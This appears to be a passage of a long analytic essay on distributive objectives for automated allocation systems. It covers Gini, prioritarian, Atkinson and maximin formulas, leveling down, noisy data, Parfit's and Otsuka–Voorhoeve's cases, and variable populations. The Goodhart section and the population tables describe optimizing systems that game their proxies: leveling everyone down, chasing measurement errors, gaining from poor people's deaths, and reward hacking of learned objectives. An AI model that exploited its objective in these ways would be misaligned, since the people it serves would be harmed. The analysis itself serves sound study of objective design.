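- At ε = 2, the loss is 1/5 − 1/10 = 0.1, while a person who starts at 100 can never add more than 1/100. No gain to ten such people is enough, however rich they become. Eleven can make up the loss if each of them rises to 1,100.

In the four-person example at ε = 2, the other three people could add at most 1/20 + 1/30 + 1/100 = 0.093 between them, so no gain to them could offset the poorest person's fall to 5. This protection weakens as the population grows. A thousand people at 100 can offset the fall by gaining about one unit each, and a million can by gaining a thousandth of a unit each.

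The reason is the shape of g(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1−ε). When ε is below 1, g rises without limit as x grows but falls only to 0 when x reaches 0, so losing everything lowers g by a finite amount. When ε is above 1, g is bounded above but falls without limit as x approaches 0. When ε is exactly 1, g is unbounded in both directions.

The finite gain that makes up for destitution can be small. At ε = 0.5, raising the richest person from 100 to 173 makes up for taking all 10 units from the poorest. Okun's answer to the bucket question was a leak of at most 60%, which Gaspar and colleagues convert to an ε of 0.43. At that value, a rise to 153 is enough. Okun was considering a $4,000 tax on a family with $45,000 to help four families with $5,000 each. A value of ε chosen for cases like that may be quite reasonable for them but still permit destitution, which Okun's question did not cover.

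Chen and Hooker also point out that when ε is 1 or more, perfect equality can tie with arbitrarily extreme inequality. At ε = 1, for example, (40, 40) ties with (1, 1,600) and with (0.01, 160,000). They add that this does not happen when ε is below 1. But those values are hardly better, because perfect equality can then tie with an outcome that leaves one person with nothing. At ε = 0.5, (40, 40) ties with (0, 160).

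### When someone has nothing

When ε is 1 or higher, a single zero income makes the equally distributed equivalent 0. The system should therefore raise that person's income to 0.01 if it can, however much the others lose, as long as their incomes stay above zero. If it can't, perhaps because the zero is really a missing record, nothing it does for anyone else changes the value, so it has no reason to help anybody. It would have a strong reason to stop counting that person, because doing so would raise the value above 0.

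A common fix is to add a constant to every income before taking logarithms. A large enough gain for the richest person can then once again outweigh taking everything from the poorest. If the constant is 1, the richest person's income has to rise from 100 to 1,110. If it is 0.01, it has to rise to about 100,000. Someone who adds the constant to stop a program from crashing is therefore also choosing, probably without knowing it, how large a gain would justify taking the poorest person's whole income.

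### Maximin and the person who is hard to help

Under maximin, (10, 20, 30, 100) is exactly as good as (10, 10, 10, 10), so a system has no reason to avoid destroying the other 120 units. Leximin removes this problem because it ranks the first distribution higher. But it shares a more serious problem with maximin, which is that it helps the worst-off person even when a small gain for them means large losses for others. Chen and Hooker illustrate this with a person who has an incurable disease and gets very little from any treatment.

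Suppose the system has 160 units of a resource to divide among four people. Three of them get one unit of welfare from each unit of the resource, and the fourth gets 0.01. Each objective applies to welfare.

| Objective | Resource for the fourth person | Welfare of the fourth person | Welfare of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 0 | 0 | 53.3 |
| Prioritarian sum, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 53.2 |
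| Prioritarian sum, ε = 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Prioritarian sum, ε = 2 | 123.1 | 1.2 | 12.3 |
| Maximin or leximin | 155.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Maximin gives 97% of the budget to one person, who ends up barely better off than under the prioritarian sum with ε = 2, and brings everyone else down to that person's level. The Gini welfare function gives that person nothing. The prioritarian sum can come close to either extreme, depending on ε. At ε = 1 it divides the resource equally, regardless of what each person can do with it.

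A limit on how much one person can use can make maximin worse. If the fourth person can't use more than 40 units, the highest possible minimum is 0.4. The system can reach it by giving the others 0.4 each and leaving 118.8 units in the warehouse, whereas leximin would hand those units out.

### Maximin with noisy measurements

So far we have assumed that the system knows exactly how well off everyone is. Suppose instead that 1,000 people all have a true welfare of 50, and that the system measures each person's welfare with a random error whose standard deviation is 10. The lowest reading will typically be about 18, because the lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. A maximin system will use whatever resources it takes to help the person with that reading, who is no worse off than anyone else. If it measures everyone again, a different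 person will almost certainly have the lowest reading, again near 18.

The effect grows slowly with the number of people. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the standard approximation that the most extreme of N noisy scores lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from the mean. For N = 1,000 this gives 3.7, somewhat more than the exact figure. If ρ is the correlation between the scores and the truth, a fixed share of that distance, 1 − ρ², is error. In the example ρ is 0, so all of it is error. If true welfare also varied with a standard deviation of 10, half would be error. The lowest reading would then be near 4, and the person with that reading would have a true welfare of about 27 on average, while the person who was actually worst off would be near 18.

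Deliberate corruption of data does more damage than random error. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) considers minimax fairness, which aims to lower the error rate of whichever group has the highest. If a group is about as small as the share of the data that an adversary can corrupt, the adversary can always raise that group's error rate, and the objective becomes useless.

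One defense is to average within groups. If the 1,000 people belong to ten groups of 100, the lowest group average will be about 48.5, close to the truth. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares giving aid to whole groups with picking out individuals, though with total welfare as the goal. Targeting groups works better when the budget is small, data is costly, average welfare is low, inequality is high, and individual welfare is hard to estimate. The drawback for maximin is that an average can hide the one person who really is at 18. Spending more on finding people can help with that. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving predictive models with expanding the capacity to screen people, and concludes that prediction is not always more important.

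### Tiny benefits to many people

Prioritarian sums let a million gains of a thousandth of a unit outweigh the halving of a poor person's income, and maximin lets a trivial gain for one person outweigh large losses for a million. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, 2010) shows that it is hard to avoid both problems. If tiny gains to the well-off can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, and the ranking satisfies replication invariance, then the worst off must have full priority, as under maximin.

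Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne's *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* illustrates the conflict with 500 people, of whom 100 have nothing and 400 have 200 each.

1. Suppose it is an improvement to give 3 units to one of the poorest people at a cost of 1 unit to each of the richest, however many of them there are. After 100 such steps, the 100 poor people have 3 each and the 400 rich people have 100 each. If each step is an improvement, the starting point can't be better than the result.
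2. Now take five people. Suppose that (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), since four people gain 100 each and only one loses 3.
3. Copy those five people 100 times. By replication invariance, 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200 is better than 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100, which contradicts the first step.

Leximin avoids the contradiction because the second step does not hold under it. Under a prioritarian sum, the first step does not hold, because the ranking depends on how many rich people there are. With the square root as g, taking 1 unit each from 48 people at 200 to give 3 units to someone with nothing is an improvement, but taking 1 unit each from 49 people is not.

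Dropping replication invariance allows a compromise that Fleurbaey and colleagues call the geometric Gini, a generalized Gini function whose weights double with each step down the ranking. Four people, for example, have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from poorest to richest. The poorest person always has more weight than everyone else combined, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a small loss to that person. However, duplicating a population can reverse which distribution is better: (3, 10) is better than (5, 5), but (3, 3, 10, 10) is worse than (5, 5, 5, 5). Fleurbaey and colleagues doubt that this is a promising solution. It looks even less promising for a system that serves millions of people, because the poorest 20 would have all but about a millionth of the total weight.

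Another way to resolve the conflict is to compare options by the largest complaint any one person has against them. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this satisfies both of the conflicting demands but can rank options in a circle. If a person's complaint is the difference between the square roots of what they get under two options, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15), so a system that kept moving to the better of two options would never stop.

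The dilemma has become harder to avoid since 2010. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2025) compares two requirements. The first is that large gains for some fixed number of people outweigh a small loss for one person. If a gain for everyone counts as an improvement, this conflicts with a minimal protection for the worst off, even without replication invariance. The second replaces the fixed number with a fixed share of the population. It is compatible with the same protection, anonymity and strong Pareto, but adding replication invariance and Pigou–Dalton brings the conflict back. A designer who wants both kinds of protection therefore has to let the verdict depend on population size.

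### Goodhart's law

Leveling down and chasing measurement errors are both examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but they need different remedies. More accurate records would help a maximin system find the people who are really worst off, but even perfect records would not stop a system that minimizes the Gini coefficient from leveling down, because the index does not measure the total being distributed.

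*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The model treats human value as made up of several attributes and gives conditions under which every proxy that leaves one out leads to catastrophe. Maximin similarly leaves out everyone except the worst off.

Even a proxy that covers every attribute can fail. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimization of it drives true value to its lowest possible level. In their simplest model, with finitely many outcomes and none of them perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one outcome. Their example is a railroad controller that can set two switches in four ways. Its proxy assigns three settings the same value people do but ranks the fourth, in which two trains collide, above the rest. The theorem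 shows that such a proxy exists, not that a designer is likely to choose it. But the errors in a distributive formula tend to lie at extremes, such as zero incomes and enormous fortunes, where nobody checked the formula against their own judgment. Strong optimization leads to these extremes.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, as all the distributive formulas here do. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent will do worse with such an objective than an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. A formula with one parameter contains very little. However, their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any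 other, and an extension relaxes this assumption only within clusters of similar outcomes. Distributive judgments have more structure than this, since the Pareto principle alone settles many comparisons, so the theorem is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is. But they also prove that, however little information the designer can supply, there is an objective and a limited degree of optimization that together improve on the starting point.

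A designer could also have the system learn its objective from people's choices between distributions, much as developers train language models on human comparisons of their answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between a learned objective and the true one grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that errors in the learned objective do more damage when developers loosen the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

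More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min{log M, K}

M is the number of comparisons, and K measures how far training may move the model from where it began. In the experiments, a large model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons in place of human judges, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on real improvement by only about 40%. Once K passes log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may undo some of it.

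The reversal gets worse the more often the learned or measured objective is wildly wrong. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), stronger optimization becomes useless when large errors are common enough relative to real differences in value, and harmful when they are even more common. Formulas that protect the very poor can turn small clerical mistakes into errors of this size. Suppose 1,000 people each have an income of 50, but one is recorded as 0.01. With ε = 2, that record contributes −100 to the objective's sum, while the other 999 contribute about −20 combined. A system maximizing this sum would cut the other 999 incomes from 50 to 10 if that were the only way to raise the mistaken figure to 50.

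## Thought experiments on leveling down, priority and risk

Hardly any philosopher would defend a system that cuts everyone's income to 1 to minimize the Gini coefficient, but philosophers disagree about whether it is an improvement in any respect when inequality disappears only because better-off people have lost something. If it is, an inequality index may deserve a place in an objective as one term among several. Otherwise, a designer should leave the index out.

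### The divided world

The debate took its present form in a 1991 lecture by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. A *telic* egalitarian thinks that inequality is bad in itself, so an outcome with less of it is in one way better. A *deontic* egalitarian wants equality for some other reason, usually justice, and objects to how an inequality came about. Suppose someone is about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally among the recipients. A telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute the goods, but a deontic egalitarian may have none, because nobody acted unfairly.

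Parfit then imagines a world divided by an ocean that no one has crossed. In one version, half the people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. Each unit of welfare is an equal benefit to whoever gets it. The first version has the higher average, 150. Someone who still thinks it worse can't blame envy or domination, because neither half knows that the other exists. A telic egalitarian can say that the inequality itself makes it worse, but a deontic egalitarian can't say this because nobody did anything wrong.

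The example also shows how much an index's value depends on whom it covers. In the first version, the Gini coefficient is 0.17 for the whole world but 0 within each half. A designer who runs a separate copy of a system in each region, and has each copy minimize inequality among that region's residents, has decided that inequality between regions doesn't matter.

### The leveling down objection

Parfit's objection to the telic view has three steps:

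1. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it happens.
2. Suppose a natural disaster takes away everything that better-off people have above the level of the rest, and benefits no one.
3. The inequality has gone, so the disaster was in one way a change for the better.

Many people can't believe the third step. It seems even less plausible when the inequality is between sighted and blind people, and the sighted lose their sight. The objection is that nothing about the result would be good. Telic egalitarians can agree that it would be wrong to blind anyone, since they also care about welfare.

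A deontic egalitarian can avoid the leveling-down objection by holding that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off. But this is a view about how to act, and a formula that uses only final amounts cannot express it, because the amounts are the same whether wind or theft produced them.

Parfit's other solution is the priority view, that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On this view, only each person's absolute level matters, so nothing is gained when someone else falls. The prioritarian sum is based on this idea.

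Parfit adds that the priority view can explain why the unequal version of the divided world is worse, but that is true only if g curves enough. With the square root as g, the unequal version is as good as everyone at 145.7, so it is better than everyone at 140. With the logarithm the figure is 141.4, which is still above 140. With g(w) = −1/w it is 133.3, so the equal version is better. In a later reprint of the lecture, Parfit puts everyone at 145 instead of 140, which makes the equal version better under the logarithm too.

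### Temkin's reply and the pluralists

Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* traces the objection's appeal to an assumption he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He offers two main counterexamples. In the first, a generation can either use up its resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people with better lives. Using up the resources is worse for nobody, because the earlier children would otherwise never have existed, but most people think it is the worse policy. In the second, mass murderers have a better afterlife than saints, and the saints don't know about this and wouldn't mind if they did.

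The philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice is bad for the saints even if they never notice it. Temkin then considered a case in which only sinners exist, and they fare better than even saints would deserve. He thinks this is unjust, but it can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another.

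Temkin also uses Ingmar Persson's argument that the Slogan conflicts with prioritarianism. Prioritarians believe that a benefit to a worse-off person improves the outcome more than an equal benefit to a better-off person. The extra improvement isn't a benefit to anybody, so prioritarians too accept value beyond what is good for people.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, answers that the leveling down objection doesn't need the Slogan. Someone can believe that deserved punishment is good even if it benefits no one, and still see nothing good in universal blindness. This seems right, but the objection then rests on a judgment that Temkin doesn't share. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Parfit concedes that this view is not absurd. He called the objection forceful but not decisive in 1991, and does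 so again in 2012.

Even if Temkin is entirely right about leveling down, that would not justify making an inequality index a system's whole objective. He says he would never blind anyone for the sake of equality, because "equality is not all that matters." His other values outweigh the gain in equality, but a system whose whole objective is an index has no other values to weigh against that gain. Subramanian likewise concludes that leveling down is a problem only for people who value nothing but equality.

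Pluralists, who value both equality and welfare, still have to choose weights. Parfit describes *moderate* egalitarians, who think leveling down is always worse overall. They can hold that half at 100 and half at 200 is better than everyone at 100, but that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse. A Gini penalty, mean × (1 − λG), gives the second judgment only if λ is above 1.08, but any λ above 1 can reward leveling down in a large population. Atkinson's equivalent, applied to welfare with ε = 3, gives both judgments and never rises when someone loses.

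Parfit insists that a moral theory must be right about what makes outcomes better, as well as which outcomes are better overall. A designer needs only the overall ranking to be right, because a system acts only on that ranking. The Gini welfare function leads to the same actions whether we read it as a mean with a penalty for inequality or as a weighted sum with no inequality term. But if a company gives one team the mean as its target and another team the Gini coefficient, the second team has a reason to level down.

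### Rawls and Harsanyi

Real systems can rarely predict the exact effects of their actions, so they usually maximize an expected value, and a distributive formula then has to rank gambles. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both treated distribution as a choice under uncertainty, asking what someone would choose for a society without knowing which of its members they would be.

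Harsanyi gave this person an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would maximize average welfare. Rawls argued for maximin.

In 1975 Harsanyi objected that maximin is an absurd way to make decisions. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls had defended it only for situations in which people have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and could face intolerable results if they gambled. A hospital system with good survival statistics does not meet the first condition, because it can estimate probabilities.

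Rawls also applied the principle much more narrowly than a maximin objective would. As Parfit notes, it applies only to the basic structure of society, ranks below equal liberty and equal opportunity, and concerns a representative member of the worst-off group. His principle therefore doesn't support a system that looks for the individual with the lowest reading.

Rawls pointed out that Harsanyi's argument assumes much of its conclusion, because self-interest plus impartiality is already close to utilitarianism. Parfit adds that someone who bears a great burden so that better-off people can gain a little may still object. Telling them that they could have rationally accepted the gamble behind a veil of ignorance doesn't answer their objection, whatever people choose in experiments that simulate the veil.

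### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published a second argument in 1955 that doesn't need a veil of ignorance. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility and that the social ranking orders gambles by the expected value of some number W. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which says that two options are equally good if each person has the same expected utility under both.

It follows that W can depend only on people's utilities, so W = F(u₁, …, uₙ). Now compare a fair coin toss between two outcomes, with utilities u and v, to a certain outcome that gives each person the average of the two. Everyone's expected utility is the same, so the options are equally good:

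F((u + v)/2) = ½F(u) + ½F(v)

The same holds for every other probability, provided there are enough possible outcomes to compare. F therefore has no curvature and must be a weighted sum, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

A prioritarian sum with a curved g, the minimum, the Gini welfare function and Atkinson's equivalent at any ε above 0 all violate this equation, so using any of them means giving up an assumption. An *ex post* objective applies the formula to each possible outcome and then takes the expected value, which violates the Pareto condition. An *ex ante* objective applies the formula to each person's expected welfare, so the social ranking no longer follows an expected value.

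Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned what the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem measure. These utilities represent a person's choices between gambles, and may not be proportional to the person's welfare. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a prioritarian sum of welfare. A designer who accepts the theorem would therefore add up utilities, but would still not know how utility relates to welfare.

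### Worse in expectation for everyone

The best-known attack on ex post prioritarianism is in Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). *Equality versus Priority* develops it with new cases. In one case, a parent has to move to a city or a suburb before learning whether a teenage daughter, Cathy, will become disabled. The probability that she will is 50%. The city has specialist treatment, so her welfare there will be 39 if she is disabled and 60 if she isn't. In the suburb it will be 30 or 70. The suburb has the higher expected welfare, 50 against 49.5, but with the square root as g, an ex post prioritarian picks the city.

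Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the formula treats one person's possible futures as if they belonged to different people. They define welfare so that the option with the higher expected value is the one an informed person would choose for Cathy's sake alone. The welfare numbers therefore already include any caution that serves her interests, and g adds further caution. If the parent chose the suburb and Cathy became disabled, the parent could still tell her that it had been the best choice for her. Nobody could say this to a disabled boy whose healthy sister was the only one who could ever have gained from the suburb.

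The problem also arises with two people. In a case of Parfit's, one of Tom and Ted is very badly off and the other is very well off, and each is equally likely to be the badly off one. One action leaves the badly off person at 20 and the other at 80. The alternative leaves them at 10 and 91. The alternative gives each man higher expected welfare, 50.5 against 50, but an ex post prioritarian chooses the first action. With the square root as g, the prioritarian would still choose it until the 91 was raised to about 105, when each man's expected welfare from the alternative would be 57.6.

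Parfit accepts this result. The first action is worse in expectation for both men, but it is certain to be better for whichever is badly off. He also argues that a doctor deciding for an unconscious patient may rightly avoid risks that the patient could rationally take. If the patient is awake and wants to take the risk, Parfit thinks the doctor should respect that choice.

This defense is weaker for a system that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly. Suppose the alternative gives 10 and 100, and Tom and Ted face the choice every day for a year, with each day's luck independent of the others. A system that applied the square root to each day's welfare would choose the first action every day. Both men would almost certainly end the year worse off than under the alternative, by about 5 units a day on average. Applying g to lifetime welfare avoids this, though Parfit also discusses prioritarians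 who give weight to how badly off people are at the time.

Parfit responds by comparing two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer agony for a hundred years. In the other, a billion people each suffer it for one minute, which adds up to slightly more agony in total. He thinks the first is clearly worse, and inequality can't be the reason because each hell is perfectly equal. But the two hells contain different numbers of people, and Parfit says at the end of the same article that his prioritarian principles don't apply when the options differ in who exists.

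### Verdicts that change when chance has acted

An ex ante objective avoids these results and fits an objection that the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose one indivisible good can go to either of two people. Giving it to the first produces (1, 0), while a coin toss produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Under anonymity the two outcomes are equally good, so every ex post objective gives the toss the same score as giving the good to the first person. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. An ex ante objective also ranks the toss higher, because each person's expected amount is 0.5.

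In Parfit's version, doctors toss a coin to decide whether to save Jack or Jill. Whoever they save will live to 80 and the other will die at 40, so each has a life expectancy of 60 before the toss. Suppose Jack wins, and the system recalculates before treatment starts. It can either treat Jack, which gives life expectancies of 80 and 40, or toss again, which returns both to 60. It ranks another toss higher every time, so neither patient ever gets treated.

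The economist Mark Machina described a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she can answer that the child has already had a chance. An AI system can give the same answer only if its objective includes past chances as well as present prospects.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe a case with no coin toss, in which two children face the same choice as Cathy, but exactly one of them will become disabled, with equal probability for each. The suburb is better for each child in expectation, so an ex ante objective selects it. Once a test shows which child will be disabled, the same objective selects the city, whatever the result. The decision therefore depends on whether the test comes before or after the move, even though everyone knows in advance that the system would choose the city once it had the result.

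The next table adds two versions. In one, the parent knows which child will be disabled. In the other, chance determines whether both children become disabled or neither does.

| Objective | Cathy alone | Two children, result known | Two children, opposite luck | Two children, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | Suburb | Suburb | Suburb | Suburb |
| Ex post prioritarian (square root) | City | City | City | City |
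| Ex ante prioritarian (square root) | Suburb | City | Suburb | Suburb |
| Expected Atkinson equivalent (ε = 0.5) | Suburb | City | City | Suburb |
| Expected Gini welfare function | Suburb | City | City | Suburb |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve favor the pattern in the last two rows, which selects the city only when one child will end up worse off than the other. Atkinson's equivalent and the matching prioritarian sum always agree when there is no risk, but they can disagree here. A programmer who swaps one for the other because it is easier to compute may therefore change what the system does.

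The results in the last two rows depend on leaving everyone else out. If the list includes just one other person, whose welfare is 50 whatever happens, both formulas switch to the city for Cathy. Parfit similarly argues against Otsuka and Voorhoeve that a person who may turn out badly off may also turn out worse off than most other people, so egalitarians have a reason to be cautious too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree, and say that their objection applies only when one sets other people aside. A deployed system usually can't set other people aside.

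Parfit proposes a hybrid view that gives priority both to people with poor prospects and to people who end up badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve prefer this to either pure version, but they object that it gives equally strong reasons for the city whether the children's luck is opposite or shared. They favor an egalitarian hybrid that counts inequality in both prospects and outcomes. Neither they nor Parfit say how much weight each half of their hybrid should have.

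### How far intuitions about cases can go

A case can refute a formula for someone who is more confident about the case than about the formula, so a designer should check how a candidate formula handles Cathy's case or Diamond's coin before using it. But people who understand a case may still disagree about it. Temkin and Parfit consider the same facts about universal blindness and reach opposite conclusions. Several philosophers, including Porter (2012) in *In Defence of the Priority View*, reject Otsuka and Voorhoeve's conclusion about Cathy's case, and several others accept it.

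Surveys give Otsuka and Voorhoeve some support. They report that people generally give the worst off more extra weight when different people's interests conflict than when one person faces a gamble, though the philosopher Greg Bognar disputes this reading of the studies. Even if a clear majority held this view, that would not show it was right. The thought experiments assume that welfare is known, nobody deserves more than anyone else and inequality has no side effects. Someone who objects to blinding the sighted may be reacting to the violence rather than to the leveling down, which is why Parfit also asks about a natural disaster.

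Intuitions are least helpful for choosing a parameter. Parfit compares an outcome where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at N and half are at 200, and asks pluralists how low N must be for the unequal outcome to be worse. He suggests they may find this hard to answer for values between 120 and 150. Under Atkinson's formula, applied to welfare, the two outcomes are equally good at N = 120 if ε is 2, and the break-even N approaches 150 only as ε goes to infinity, which is maximin. Someone unsure across that whole range is therefore still undecided between ε = 2 and maximin.

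## What happens when the population can change

Parfit's prioritarian principles require that the same people exist whatever is decided, which is true of few large decisions. A health system affects who dies, a housing policy affects who moves away, and almost any policy that lasts for decades affects who is born. When the population can change, each candidate objective can improve without anyone's life getting better. The next table starts from the same four people as before.

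| Change | Gini | Mean × (1 − Gini) | Harmonic mean (Atkinson, ε = 2) | Minimum | Sum of √x | Sum of −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 10 | 23.1 | −0.193 |
| Remove the person with 10 | 0.356 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 20 | 19.9 | −0.093 |
| Remove everyone except the person with 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | −0.010 |
| Add 96 people with 100 | 0.024 | 95.3 | 86.7 | 10 | 983.1 | −1.153 |
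| Add one person with 9 | 0.478 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 9 | 26.1 | −0.304 |

Removing the poorest person improves every score except the sum of square roots, and removing the next two improves the same scores again. Adding 96 rich people cuts the Gini coefficient by about 95%, although the three poorer people are as poor as before.

The last two columns are prioritarian sums with ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, yet they give opposite results when people are removed. They differ because of the constant term in g. When the population size n is fixed, adding any number k to g raises every option's score by nk, so the ranking stays the same. When n varies, k affects whether a person's existence raises or lowers the total. With g(x) = −1/x, every term is negative, so removing anyone raises the sum, and an empty population gets the highest possible score, 0. If k is 1/20, each term becomes 1/20 − 1/x, which is positive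 above 20 and negative below it. Removing the person with 100 now lowers the sum by 0.04, while removing the person with 10 still raises it by 0.05.

At ε = 1, the unit of measurement has the same effect. A person with $500 raises a sum of logarithms if the data are in dollars but lowers it if they are in thousands of dollars. A developer who rescales the data for convenience may therefore give the system a reason to get rid of that person.

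### Deaths that reduce measured poverty

Economists have met this problem in poverty statistics. The simplest statistic is the headcount ratio, the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. If the line is 15, the ratio for the four people is 25%, and it drops to zero if the person with 10 dies. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) point out in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* that all the commonly used poverty measures have this flaw, including those that consider how far below the line people are.

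The correction keeps the dead in the population until they would have reached a normal lifespan of about 80 years. In the simplest version, incomes never change and one newborn with the same income replaces each person who dies. If the person with 10 lives for 45 years and the others for 80, the population includes one poor person who is alive and another who would still be alive with a normal lifespan. Two of the five people counted are then poor, so the headcount ratio is 40%.

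The correction requires an imaginary income for the dead. A poor person's early death leaves measured poverty unchanged if this income equals what they had in life, and raises it if the income is lower. Kanbur and Mukherjee give an example with a normal lifespan of 100 years and an imaginary income of zero. In one country, 20% of people live exactly at subsistence level and die at 50. In another, 15% live at that level and die at 30. The corrected shortfall is 10% in the first country and 10.5% in the second, so measured poverty is higher in the country with the smaller share of poor people.

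In *Too Young to Die*, Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) treat an early death as a deprivation whether or not the person was poor. They add the years that people spent in poverty to the years that others lost by dying before 50, and divide the sum by the total years lived and lost. For low- and middle-income countries in 2015, they count 703 million years in extreme poverty and 402 million lost years. Deprivation was therefore 17.2%, compared with a headcount ratio of 11.7%. Lost years make up 36% of all deprivation, so they estimate that ignoring early death understates deprivation by at least 36%. This estimate depends on two choices they consider cautious, setting the age threshold at 50 and giving a lost year the same weight as a year in poverty. With a threshold of 80, the understatement would exceed 60%.

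In Botswana, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5% between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 to 45.6 years during the HIV epidemic. A system rewarded for reducing that share would have counted the decade as a success.

Even with a penalty for deaths, a measure can improve when a poor person dies. Baland and colleagues imagine a society in which two people are born each year and nobody lives for more than two years. The score is the average of the headcount ratio and the share of people who have died early, so lower is better. When both one-year-olds are alive and poor, the score is 0.25. If one of them has died, it is 0.29, but if both have died, it is 0.25 again. The second death improves the score because the headcount ratio counts only the living, while the share of early deaths is taken over the living and the dead.

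Their own index avoids this by using one population throughout, but additional deaths still improve the score if the weight on a lost year, relative to a year in poverty, is lower than the share of living people who are poor. In 1990, when the headcount ratio was 44.9%, that weight would have needed to be at least 0.449. Neither correction accounts for births, so a system could still improve either measure by preventing poor people from being born.

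### Shares, numbers and copies

Poverty also appears to fall when rich people arrive. Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, describes a population of 100 poor people that gains 100 rich ones. The headcount ratio falls from 100% to 50%, though no poor person is better off. The United Nations used this ratio in its Millennium Development Goals, which aimed to halve the proportion of people living on less than a dollar a day. Hassoun proposes as an axiom that merely adding a rich person should never reduce poverty. One objection to this axiom is that a country seems poorer if a person picked at random is more likely to be poor.

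That objection fits replication invariance, which requires that copying a whole population leave a measure unchanged. Economists usually rely on this axiom to compare populations of different sizes, but Hassoun and Subramanian (2012), in *An aspect of variable population poverty comparisons*, show that it conflicts with other plausible axioms. One conflict needs only Hassoun's axiom and the assumption that lifting someone out of poverty reduces poverty:

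1. Start with one poor person and one rich person. Copying them gives two poor and two rich people, with the same level of poverty.
2. Make one of the two poor people rich. Now there are one poor and three rich people, so poverty is lower than it was at the start.
3. Adding two rich people to the original pair produces the same result, and by Hassoun's axiom this can't have reduced poverty.

The number of poor people avoids the contradiction because it violates replication invariance, while the headcount ratio avoids it because it violates Hassoun's axiom. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, discusses a compromise that multiplies the number of poor people by their share of the population. In Hassoun's example this product falls from 100 to 50, so a system could still lower it by attracting rich people. All three measures fall when a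 poor person dies.

Inequality indices have a similar difficulty. Subramanian (2010), in *Variable Populations and Inequality-Sensitive Ethical Judgments*, considers societies in which one person has everything, such as (0, 100). Adding another person with nothing shouldn't increase inequality, because it is already as extreme as it can be. So (0, 0, 100) should be no more unequal than (0, 100). Adding a second person with 100 to (0, 0, 100) should reduce inequality. But by replication invariance, the resulting society, (0, 0, 100, 100), is exactly as unequal as (0, 100). So (0, 0, 100) must be more unequal than (0, 100), which contradicts the first judgment.

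The Gini coefficient is 0.50 for (0, 100) and 0.67 for (0, 0, 100), so a system that minimizes it has a reason to prevent the additional person with nothing from existing. Subramanian suggests dividing an index by the highest value it can take in a population of that size, which gives both societies a score of 1 but violates replication invariance. The incentive remains in less extreme cases. For the four people in the table, the adjusted Gini coefficient falls from 0.58 to 0.53 when the poorest person is gone.

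### Unequal pairs and an empty world

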